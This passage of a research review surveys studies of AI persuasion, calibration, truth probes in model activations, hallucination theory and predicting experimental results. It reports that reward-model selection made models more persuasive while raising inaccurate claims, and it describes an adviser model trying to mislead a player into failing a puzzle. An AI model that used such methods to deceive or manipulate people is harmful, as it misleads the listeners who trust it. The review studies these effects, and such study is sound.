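The 2026 contest showed that language models can out-persuade experts, largely by supplying many facts quickly, but it did not settle how much skill this took. Models may have a real but narrow skill at picking the reply most likely to persuade a listener at a given point in a conversation. Or they may simply deliver information fluently, which takes little judgement of the listener. Some experiments address this by varying how a model persuades. Others test abilities that a good persuader would seem to need, such as working out what a listener knows and wants.

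### Learning from past listeners

The clearest case of a model learning persuasion from experience is in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, which *Science* published in December 2025. The researchers tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 42,357 people in the United Kingdom. They report 76,977 participants, but that figure counts many people more than once because they took part repeatedly. They measured persuasion in much the same way as in the later contest.

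In the first of three rounds, the researchers collected many conversations and recorded how much each listener's opinion changed. They tried two ways of learning from this data. One was to train open models from Meta's Llama family to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations.

The other was selection by a reward model. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict from a partial conversation how persuasive the whole would be. In a new conversation, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, the reward model scored each draft, and the software sent only the top-scoring one. Suppose a listener has objected that a fuel tax would hurt rural drivers. One draft might give figures on rural incomes, and another might restate the case for the tax. The reward model would score them based on how earlier listeners had reacted to similar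 exchanges. The researchers gave it no criteria for a good argument. The persuading model's weights did not change, so whatever the system learned from past listeners was in the reward model.

Selection added an average of 2.3 points to the Llama models' persuasive effect, which started at 7.3 points. Imitation added 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. A likely reason is that some conversations end in a large shift only because the listener was easy to persuade, and a model that imitates them copies everything in them, useful or not. The reward model was also trained on many conversations that were less successful, so it could learn what distinguished the successful ones.

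This is good evidence that persuasion has a regularity a model can learn from feedback, and the gain held up in new conversations. However, the issues came largely from the same pool as the training conversations, so the experiment is weaker evidence about unfamiliar subjects. The gain was much smaller for commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, at 0.6 points on a starting effect of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' drafts are more alike, which gives the reward model less to choose from.

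A record of final opinions also doesn't show which of several replies changed the listener's mind. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) addresses this with a simulated listener, a language model given a hidden profile of concerns and motives. During the conversation, the simulated listener also judges the persuader's progress, for instance whether its concerns have been addressed, and training rewards the persuader for that progress as well as for the final result. This gives much more frequent feedback than human listeners can. However, the persuader learns what persuades a language model, and people may respond differently.

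### What raised persuasion, and what it cost

Hackenburg and colleagues also varied the instructions, the model's size and the information it had about the listener. The table compares the average gains.

| Change | Starting effect (points) | Gain (points) | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection by reward model, Llama models | 7.3 | 2.3 | 32% |
| Selection by reward model, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 | 6% |
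| Telling the model to supply information | 8.3 | 2.3 | 27% |
| Ten times more computing power in pretraining (projected) | 10.6 | 1.6 | 15% |
| Personal details about the listener | 8.5 | 0.4 | 5% |

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that post-training increased persuasiveness by "as much as 51%". This best case is about the size of the gain in the smallest Llama model the researchers trained for persuasion, whose effect rose from roughly 6 points to 9 according to the July 2025 preprint. That made a model small enough to run on a laptop at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Ordinary post-training by developers can matter even more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and the researchers believe the two differ only in post-training. OpenAI has not published what it changed,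 so the cause is unclear.

Tests of different instructions count against the idea that models persuade by reading people. Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight sets of instructions, and the best one told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence. Two others told it to draw out the listener's views at length before arguing (deep canvassing) or to tie the argument to the listener's own values (moral reframing). Both require much more attention to the listener, and both did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. The researchers caution that models may be bad at these methods, or that people may not accept empathy from a machine, so the methods could still work well for human persuaders.

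Personal details about the listener made the models only slightly more persuasive. Some models received the listener's starting attitude and reasons, and some also received nine further facts, such as age, education and party. No version of this added more than 1 point. In Salvi's debates, by contrast, GPT-4 beat human opponents only when it had such details. The British experiment was far larger, so its estimate is probably closer to the truth for political issues. But models may still be able to use knowledge of a listener. If most people respond to the same arguments in much the same way, as the researchers think, even a model that understood each listener perfectly would gain little from the details.

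The gains came with a loss of accuracy. A fact-checking model rated 81 per cent of all claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. When told to supply information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Selection by the reward model lowered the Llama models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Imitation raised it by 4.9 points but did not make the models more persuasive. The researchers also identified the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, given the combination of model, instructions and training. These conversations moved listeners by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4, and 30 per cent of the claims in them were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent.

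False claims do not seem to make models more persuasive. The researchers told one Llama model to make up information, and it did not become significantly more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Better evidence is that conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. A model pushed to produce more claims may run out of facts it can reliably recall. The reward model was trained only on listeners' reactions, so its training did not discourage this.

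### Choosing what to tell a listener

Supplying more information usually helps a persuader in political conversations. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game in which a persuader can lose by doing so. Theory of mind is the ability to understand behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires. *Planning* theory of mind, as the paper defines it, is using that understanding to work out how to change what someone thinks or does.

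The persuader wants a listener to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust, so there are nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine, but the listener doesn't know four of them. The listener at first prefers a different proposal and would switch to the persuader's choice after learning two particular facts. A listener who learned all the facts would choose the third proposal, so the persuader has to withhold some of them.

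The persuader can see what the listener knows and values in the *revealed* condition, but has to find out by asking in the *hidden* condition. In the first experiment, the listener was a program that answered questions truthfully but gave no other information. It always chose the best proposal given its assigned values and the facts it had, so flattery and rhetoric had no effect.

A persuader could also win by luck. Two of the nine facts are needed, two ruin the case and five make no difference. If a persuader states n facts at random, perhaps repeating some, the chance of winning is

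P = (7/9)^n × [1 − 2 × (6/7)^n + (5/7)^n]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both ruinous facts, and the bracketed term is the chance of then including both necessary ones. The result peaks at 7.5 per cent when n is 6. Moore and colleagues compared human persuaders with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. The table shows the percentage of games each won.

| Listener | Condition | Human persuaders | o3 |
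|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Hidden | 29 | 6 |
| Program | Revealed | 22 | 65 |
| Person with assigned values | Hidden | 34 | 51 |
| Person with assigned values | Revealed | 35 | 66 |
| Person with own values | Hidden | 37 | 43 |
| Person with own values | Revealed | 54 | 94 |

Against the program in the hidden condition, o3 did no better than chance. It stated 5.3 facts per game on average, and by the formula a persuader who states five facts at random wins about 7 per cent of the time. Human persuaders stated only 2.5 facts per game. Choosing that many at random would win at most 5 per cent of games, but the humans won 29 per cent. They asked more questions than o3 (6.1 per game, against 4.7) and chose their facts more carefully. Since o3 did ask questions, it may have failed because it started stating facts before it had learned enough.

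The results changed when people replaced the program as the listener. In the hidden condition, o3 won at least as often as human persuaders, although neither of its leads was statistically significant, and it now asked less than one question per game. In the revealed condition, it won significantly more often with both kinds of human listener. Moore and colleagues then worked out what the program would have chosen after the same conversations. In the hidden games with assigned values, human persuaders and o3 would each have won only 2 per cent of the time, so both were persuading people by means that did not work on the program.

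People with assigned values made the same choice as the program in 61 per cent of games, an equally good one in 20 per cent and a better one in 19 per cent, so gullibility was not the explanation. They sometimes volunteered what they wanted, and some proposals suited both sides. Listeners with their own values could also change them. In one conversation, o3 seemed to try to change a listener's values by arguing that tight safety controls often hide problems.

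Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 persuades without planning around the listener's mind. They think it has learned which kinds of message tend to go with success but has no model of how a listener's beliefs and desires produce a choice. They acknowledge other explanations for its failure with the program, including general trouble with planning over several steps and the unfamiliarity of a partner who never volunteers anything. The results also come from a single model, which newer ones have since surpassed, and from few games with human listeners. The researchers discarded 182 of 413 games with assigned values and 224 of 422 with real ones because the listener's first choice did not fit those values. The 94 per cent comes from only 18 games.

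Because o3 could persuade people while finding out very little about them, the results partly support fluent delivery as the explanation. But human persuaders did much the same when the listener was a person, so this does not distinguish o3 from ordinary human persuaders. Fluency alone also does not easily explain how o3 won 65 per cent of its games against the program, because winning required it to work out which facts would change one particular listener's choice and withhold the rest. It did this well once it was given the listener's knowledge and values.

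### Following an argument and resisting one

Models may also be able to persuade people without fully understanding the argument they are having. De Wynter and Yuan (2026), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, had people and models debate informally, then questioned the models about those debates. The models argued coherently and could change the opinions of their opponents and the audience, though people became more critical when they knew or suspected that an AI was involved. But the models did poorly on questions about how good an argument was or whether it had supporting premises.

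De Wynter and Yuan's result could mean that the models produce persuasive text without understanding how its arguments fit together, or that they have a skill they cannot describe, as Polanyi's pianist does. Some of the models' wrong answers about the quality of an argument may be differences of opinion, since good judges can disagree about it. Their failure to identify whether a claim has a supporting premise is more worrying, because that is closer to a matter of fact. But the result concerns explicit analysis, so it gives little reason to prefer either account of persuasion. Both allow a model to argue well and analyse badly.

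Resisting persuasion is a related ability, since a persuader who understands how arguments work on people should be somewhat better at noticing attempts to mislead them. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Oktar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto goal squares and can easily get one stuck for good. One model played while another gave advice, trying either to help the player or to make it fail. The adviser had the solution from a planning program, so its score did not depend on its ability to solve the puzzle. In some games, the researchers warned the player about possible deception.

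Robinson and colleagues scored persuasion only where it could have made a difference. A misleading adviser earned credit if the player failed a puzzle that it had solved alone, and a helpful adviser earned credit if the player solved one that it had failed alone. They called the ability to tell good advice from bad *vigilance*:

vigilance = (good responses to advice − bad responses) / trials where advice could matter

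A player responds well by following helpful advice or ignoring misleading advice. A player that responded well in 12 of 20 trials with such advice and badly in the other 8 would score 0.2. Following all advice, or ignoring all of it, would not raise the score.

Across five models, skill at solving puzzles, persuading and staying vigilant did not consistently go together. GPT-5 solved every puzzle alone and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 28 per cent, but being good at the game did not guarantee that a model could spot bad advice, even after a warning. Models wrote more reasoning when the advice was malicious, including in games where they went on to follow it. Five models and ten puzzles are too few to show how weakly the abilities are related. Sakhawat, Anonta and Fahim's *AREG* reports a similar split in a negotiation game in which one model tries to extract money from another. Success at persuading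 and success at resisting had a correlation of only 0.33.

In a revised version of Robinson and colleagues' paper, six models could tell malicious advice from helpful advice when asked. The tasks were web navigation, online shopping and merging computer code, and the models estimated how good a position the advised action would lead to, on a scale from −1 to 1. Their estimates averaged −0.47 for malicious advice and 0.54 for helpful advice. This points to a cause other than fluent delivery for the split between persuasion and vigilance. The split alone seems to favour fluent delivery, because if both skills drew on one general understanding of other minds, models that were good at one should usually be good at the other.

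The models still followed bad advice, which Robinson and colleagues attribute to naive trust. They suspect that training on human ratings encourages this trust, because raters reward a model for doing what they ask. A system that judged the advised action without seeing the adviser's words raised success under malicious advice by 36 percentage points, and a simple warning raised it by 18. Both made the models less successful when the advice was good. A model can therefore have the judgement to resist persuasion without using it, so low vigilance is poor evidence that it doesn't understand persuasion.

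### How much judgement the skill needs

Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of claims a model makes accounts for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness across all their conditions, and 75 per cent among commercial models. This suggests that models persuade largely through fluent delivery, especially the models that most people use.

The reward model is the best evidence that models learned to do more than add claims. Across the different instructions, each additional claim went with a gain of about 0.30 points. Selection by the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation to the Llama models' output, which at that rate would have produced a gain of about 0.35 points, but the actual gain was 2.3 points. The rate may be higher for models that start with few claims, but it would have to be nearly seven times as high to account for the whole gain. The reward model had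 probably learned to recognise better replies as well as ones with more claims.

It is less clear whether these replies were better for a particular listener or would have been better for almost anyone. The small effect of personal details suggests that the replies had fairly general appeal. Choosing them would still be a tacit skill, since the reward model gives a score without reasons, but it would involve judging arguments more than judging people. Researchers could test this by sending the reply that the reward model chose for one listener to another listener at a similar point in a conversation about the same issue. If it worked just as well, the system would have needed very little understanding of the first listener.

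## Telling true statements from false ones

Listeners' reactions teach a model little about truth, so any skill at claim assessment must come from somewhere else. A model reads an enormous number of true and false statements in pretraining, hardly any of them labelled as either. Researchers have tested whether this is enough for a model to judge a statement from memory. Most of their experiments use questions with an agreed answer, such as who wrote a particular book, so that they can score the model's judgements.

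### Calibration and ten claims

A good judge of claims also knows how sure to be. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right, so that 70 per cent of the claims given 70 per cent turn out to be true. If C is the stated confidence and Z is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, perfect calibration means

Pr(Z = 1 | C) = C

Suppose three assessors consider the same ten claims. Four of the first five claims are true, and two of the last five.

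| Assessor | Confidence in first five | Confidence in last five | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| C | 100% | 80% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.71 |

The calibration error is the average distance between stated confidence and the share of claims that were true. The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim received more confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for someone who cannot tell true claims from false ones and 1 for someone who gives every true claim more confidence than any false one.

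A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but B doesn't help anyone decide which claims to believe. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that anyone can get a calibration error of zero by always stating their overall accuracy. C separates true claims from false ones exactly as well as A does but is far too sure of all of them. Calibration and discrimination are different abilities, so a poor judge can score well in a study that measures only one of them.

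### Whether models can tell when they are right

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) studied Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion weights. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models gave well-calibrated probabilities to the letters, and calibration improved with model size. But when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration got worse.

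For open questions, the model first proposed an answer and then estimated the probability, called P(True), that the answer was correct. This was harder because models tend to rate their own answers as plausible, but P(True) still distinguished right answers from wrong ones. It worked better when the model was first shown several of its other attempts at the same question.

The researchers also trained an extra output, called P(IK) for "I know", to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly. After training on trivia, this output could partly distinguish the arithmetic, coding and story-completion questions the model could answer from those it couldn't, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated on these new tasks.

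These results mostly concern models that had only been pretrained. A version with post-training on human ratings looked miscalibrated, but a single adjustment that made all its probabilities less extreme corrected much of this on several tests. The post-training had apparently made the model overconfident without destroying the information behind its probabilities.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) confirms some of this. It put 200 private questions to 15 recent models and used the Brier score to grade the confidence they stated in words. Larger models and longer reasoning generally helped, as size had in 2022. However, newer models were not always better calibrated, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models scored worse than a baseline that guesses at random with suitably low confidence. Two models beat the human tester, a modest standard if that was one person. The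 comparison with 2022 is loose, because Kadavath and colleagues mostly read probabilities from the network instead of asking for a number in words.

A model can also predict, to some extent, which problems near the limit of its ability it will solve. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50 per cent chance of proving or disproving. It assigned a probability to each, then attempted the 87 that remained after an audit. The AUROC was 0.714, about the same as assessor A's. This is far from reliable, but the model had already excluded problems it thought it was unlikely to solve, which made the rest harder to rank. Nobody had published solutions to these problems, so the model could not have estimated its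 chances by remembering the answers.

### Looking for truth inside the network

A model's answers are only one place to look for its judgement. As a model reads a statement, each of its layers produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that tests what information these numbers carry. To train one, researchers collect statements that they have labelled true or false, run them through the model and record the activations at one layer. They then adjust the probe's weights until its output matches the labels as closely as possible. For an activation list h, the probe's output is

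probability of "true" = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

where w holds one weight for each activation and b is a constant. The weights pick out a direction in the space of possible activations, and statements further along it get a higher probability. The language model itself does not change. If the probe also works on statements left out of its training, the activations must contain something that goes with truth.

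Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, found a way to train a probe without labels. They turned each question into two statements, one answering yes and the other no. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's probabilities that these statements are true, training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

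The first term is large when the two probabilities do not add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second term penalises probabilities close to 0.5. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. A probe that got every answer backwards would score just as well, so somebody still has to work out which end of the direction means "true".

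Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used labelled statements to find a truth direction, which they defined as the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. Shifting the model's activations along this direction could make it treat a false statement as true, so the model was using the information about truth in its activations. They concluded that sufficiently large models represent the truth of simple statements along a line.

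*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models learn to separate true statements from false ones because it helps them predict text. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false near false, so a document that has already got two facts wrong is more likely to get a third wrong. A one-layer network trained on text with this property first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false, which then improved its predictions. The paper reports a similar pattern in ordinary pretrained models. This answers the first two questions about tacit skill for simple facts, since there is a regularity to learn and next-word prediction provides feedback on it. But the regularity is in how writers behave, so a model relying on it would classify a mistake as true if nearly all reliable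 writers made it.

### What a truth probe might be tracking

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann objected that training a probe finds whatever feature best separates the true and false statements, which may not be truth. In a list of statements about cities, the true ones also contain more familiar pairs of words. A probe that detected familiarity would classify "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" correctly, but it would get "Paris is not in France" wrong because the familiar pair is still there. They found that probes trained on statements without negation did fail on negated ones.

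*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) repeated this test at every layer. From the fourth layer onwards, probes trained on the simplest facts were nearly perfect on similar facts. Between the fourth and tenth layers, however, their AUROC on negated versions of those facts was close to 0, meaning they ranked false statements above true ones almost every time, as a familiarity detector would. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negation well. Levinstein and Herrmann were therefore right about the early layers, but the probes don't fail throughout the network.

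Passing the negation test rules out simple word association, but it still doesn't establish that a probe tracks truth. A probe for what most people believe would also pass, since people who believe a statement reject its negation. Separating truth from common belief requires statements that most people get wrong but the model can be expected to get right.

The same problem is more serious for the method without labels. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the method first removes the most prominent difference between the paired statements, which is the wording of yes and no, and then assumes that the next most prominent difference is knowledge. That difference may be something else. For instance, if every prompt mentioned a character's opinion, "this is what the character thinks" would satisfy the consistency formula as well as "this is true".

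Another question is whether a model has one general direction for truth or many separate ones. *The Geometry of Truth* suggested that a direction found with one kind of fact works on others. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compared directions for correct answers across different tasks and found them nearly at right angles, which it offers as the reason probes trained on one task often fail on another. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles, so the tasks seem to share very little. The two findings are compatible if simple facts about cities and companies share a direction and other skills have their own. A model's claim assessment would then be as uneven as the expertise of Kahneman and Klein's auditors, and success at trivia would be weak evidence of good judgement elsewhere.

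### Knowing an answer without giving it

The closest measured analogue of knowing more than one can tell is in *Inside-Out*, where Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's activations contain more factual knowledge than its output shows. To compare the two, they used one definition of knowledge for both. For a given question, they paired each of a set of correct answers with each of a set of plausible wrong ones. A model's knowledge of the fact, K, is the share of these pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if the model ranks every pair correctly and 0 otherwise.

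The result depends on where the scores come from. *External* scores use only the probabilities the model assigns to words. *Internal* scores can use its activations, and Gekhman and colleagues got theirs from a probe. They tested Gemma, a Google model with 9 billion weights, on which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The candidates included two correct answers (Volvo and Volvo Buses) and four wrong ones (BMW, BMW Group, BMW engines and Stellantis), which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer.

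| Source of the score | Type | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of writing the answer | External | 3 of 8 |
| The same, adjusted for the answer's length | External | 2 of 8 |
| P(True), the probability of calling the answer correct | External | 5 of 8 |
| Probe on the activations | Internal | 8 of 8 |

Gemma gave "BMW" a 76 per cent chance of being its answer, but the probe ranked both correct answers, Volvo Buses and Volvo, above every wrong one. Its scores were low, however, with Volvo Buses at 0.465 and Volvo at 0.080, just ahead of BMW Group at 0.065. Every score was below 0.5, so anyone who read them as probabilities would reject all the candidates.

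The full study used roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, chosen because their answers are hard to guess. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and added the correct answer if the model had never produced it. Another language model marked the answers, and a manual check found it over 99 per cent accurate. The probe measured more knowledge than the best external score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. Its K was 40 per cent higher on average, ranging from 14 per cent higher for Llama to 57 per cent higher for Gemma.

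In 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. Counting only cases where the model also gave that answer a probability below 1 per cent lowers the figure to 7.2 per cent. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. The model's failure to produce these answers also limits what a better judge could achieve. Letting the probe choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent, but it would have reached 32.0 per cent if the correct answer had always been among them.

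By the researchers' definition, hidden knowledge exists only if an internal score beats every possible external one, but they tested just three external scores, after early attempts with confidence stated in words had done badly. The comparison also somewhat favoured the probe, which was trained on 2,000 labelled questions, while the external scores had no training. The researchers kept the training facts separate from the test facts, so the probe could not have memorised the answers, but it did learn which activations to use. An external method with similar training might have narrowed the gap. P(True) beat the other external scores in every setting, which suggests that asking the model to check an answer instead of supplying one brings out part of the hidden knowledge.

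Adding the correct answer by hand may also have affected the results. When every sampled answer was wrong, the added answer was both the only correct candidate and the only one from a database, so the probe might have responded to something about its form. Adding wrong answers from the same database would have tested this. The study used only one wording per question and fairly small models, so the size of the gap in current models is unknown.

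Even if the result holds up, it is not quite tacit skill as Polanyi described it. His pianist can still play, whereas Gemma did not give the right answer. Whether a model can report its reasons, as opposed to facts, is a separate question.

### Why judging and generating go together

Models that carry so much information about truth still produce confident falsehoods, often called hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that some hallucinations are a statistical consequence of pretraining, even if the training text contains no errors. They link the errors a model generates to those it would make in sorting statements into valid and invalid.

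They imagine a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items are valid statements drawn from the training text, and the other half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test without further training. If there are |E| plausible errors, a statement counts as valid when the model would generate it with a probability above 1/|E|, and as an error otherwise. The researchers then prove that

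err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

- *err* is the share of the model's own output that is wrong.
- *err_iiv* is the share of test items that the model misclassifies.
- *|V| / |E|* is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible errors. For a person's birthday, there are two valid responses (the date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong dates, so the ratio is about 0.005.
- *δ* measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training text that does.

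If a model misclassifies 20 per cent of birthday items and δ is 0.02, at least 0.40 − 0.005 − 0.02, or about 37 per cent, of the birthdays it generates must be wrong.

The factor of 2 appears because each kind of item makes up half the test. Doubling the misclassification rate gives the share of errors that the model rates too high plus the share of valid text that it rates too low. Each error above the threshold has a probability of more than 1/|E|, so these errors make up at least as large a share of the model's output as they do of all errors. A well-calibrated model puts about the same share of its output below the threshold as the training text does. Valid statements below the threshold make up only a small share of the model's output, at most |V|/|E|, because each has a probability of no more than 1/|E|, so the rest of the output there must be errors.

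Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If the model gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down or up would improve its predictions, so training pushes it to make that correction. That leaves misclassification as the main term. Models classify spelling well and rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but they cannot work out a birthday they have not seen because birthdays follow none. Kalai and colleagues show that, for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the error rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent wrong. In terms of the first question about tacit skill, birthdays have no regularity for the model to learn.

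We can infer less about a model's judgement from the inequality than it may seem. The classifier in the proof uses the model's probability of generating a statement, which was one of the weaker scores in *Inside-Out*. A probe on the same model might classify statements much better, even though the model would still generate the errors. The inequality also gives only a minimum error rate, so a model that does well on the test could still make many mistakes for other reasons.

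The minimum applies to calibrated models and disappears for a model that is miscalibrated in this sense. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors and have a large δ. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a shorter account of the research, therefore rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, since models can decline to answer when they are uncertain.

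### Grading that rewards a guess

Post-training could teach models to decline to answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while admitting uncertainty always scores 0. Nine of the ten popular tests that the researchers examined graded this way, and the tenth gave only partial credit for abstaining. Developers choose between models partly by these scores, which favour a model that guesses over one that admits uncertainty.

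"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for declining. At a threshold of 75 per cent, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 60 per cent sure would average 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6 points, by answering, so it should decline, while one that is 80 per cent sure would average 0.2 points and should answer.

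The peer-reviewed successor, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds evidence from newer models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it got over three-quarters of its answers wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. When the models were told how errors would be scored, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini, so caution had led it to decline some questions it could answer.

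The researchers also tried a remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and declined if its two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced the number of correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. The experiment confirms that ordinary grading penalises caution, but it does not measure how much of the overconfidence in released models comes from developers optimising for accuracy. Training on human ratings could also produce overconfidence. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

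If training suppresses the expression of uncertainty, the uncertainty itself should still be detectable inside the model. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports such a signal. A simple probe could read a well-calibrated estimate of the model's accuracy from its activations, but the model's stated confidence lay along a separate direction, almost at right angles to the first. When the researchers steered the stated confidence to match the internal estimate, calibration improved substantially in every model they tested. This is evidence against reading the 2022 results as showing that a model with a good internal estimate of its accuracy will also express it. The finding fits the argument about grading, but it would also fit a model that had never learned to connect the two, because the expressions of confidence in pretraining text are other people's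 and are unrelated to the model's own accuracy.

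## Predicting how an experiment came out

Predicting the result of an experiment that was unreported when a model's training ended is a stricter test of judgement than recalling facts, because the model cannot have read the answer. Each prediction can be checked against the actual result. Scientists make such predictions whenever they decide that an experiment is not worth running, often without being able to say exactly why. Researchers have tested whether models can make them in neuroscience, machine learning and the social sciences.

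### Choosing between two abstracts

The best-known test is BrainBench, from *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024). The task is to tell a real abstract, published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023, from a copy with a different main result. For the 200 pairs in the main set, neuroscientists changed the result but left the background and methods alone. They might turn "decreases" into "increases" or swap the roles of two brain regions, then adjust other sentences so that the abstract still made sense. Results were similar on another 100 pairs that used GPT-4's alterations.

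The researchers did not ask the models which version was right. They measured the perplexity of each version, which is how surprising the text is to the model. If the model gives the t words of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₜ, each based on the words before it, then

perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₜ) / t]

Suppose a model gives the three words of "lesions impaired recall" probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2. Their product is 0.008, whose cube root is 0.2, so the perplexity is 1 / 0.2, or 5. If the second word is instead "improved", with a probability of 0.05, and the other probabilities stay the same, the product falls to 0.001 and the perplexity rises to 10. The version with the lower perplexity counts as the model's prediction, which here is that lesions impaired recall.

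Both versions of an abstract open with the same text, so a language model assigns that text the same probabilities in each. Its choice between the versions depends on the altered words and the words after them. The methods still matter because they make some results more probable than others.

The model writes nothing, so it gives no reasons for its judgement. Its choice comes from adding up hundreds of small differences in probability. A neuroscientist who thinks one version looks wrong can at least try to say why. Luo and colleagues suspect that prediction in neuroscience relies on many noisy signals from different subfields. If so, writing out the reasoning step by step would not help.

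The 15 models averaged 81.4 per cent, compared with 63.4 per cent for 171 human experts, who had about ten years' experience on average. Answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on an item were right 66.2 per cent of the time. Models with 7 billion weights did about as well as larger ones. Versions tuned for conversation did worse than the pretrained versions they came from, which suggests that the skill came from pretraining. Further training on neuroscience papers added 3 percentage points to one model's score. Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes* reports that the resulting model, BrainGPT, scored 86 per cent.

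These scores come from early open models, such as Llama 2. Calculating perplexity requires access to a model's word probabilities, which companies often withhold, so newer studies mostly ask models to answer in words.

Luo and colleagues measured a model's confidence by the gap between the two perplexities. They sorted the pairs into 20 groups by the size of this gap. Every model was more accurate when the gap was larger, just as the experts were more accurate when they rated their confidence higher. The researchers call this calibration, but the gap can only show which predictions are more likely to be right than others, because it is not a probability.

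### Small models and reversed text

Small models can predict how an experiment came out. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) trained three versions of GPT-2, an old and small design, from scratch on neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022. The smallest, with 124 million weights, matched the human experts on BrainBench, and the largest, with 774 million, beat them.

The researchers then trained models of the same designs on the same papers with the characters reversed, so that "neuron" became "noruen". These models predicted text less well overall but did at least as well on BrainBench. Their small lead was not statistically significant, and a comparison of three model sizes could easily miss a modest difference.

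A reversed abstract starts with the conclusion and ends with the background, so the model has to predict the methods from the results. No scientist forms an expectation about an experiment that way. Luo, Ramscar and Love conclude that language models are general pattern learners, and they warn against treating success on such tasks as evidence of humanlike processing. The result is less strange than it looks, because of a basic rule of probability:

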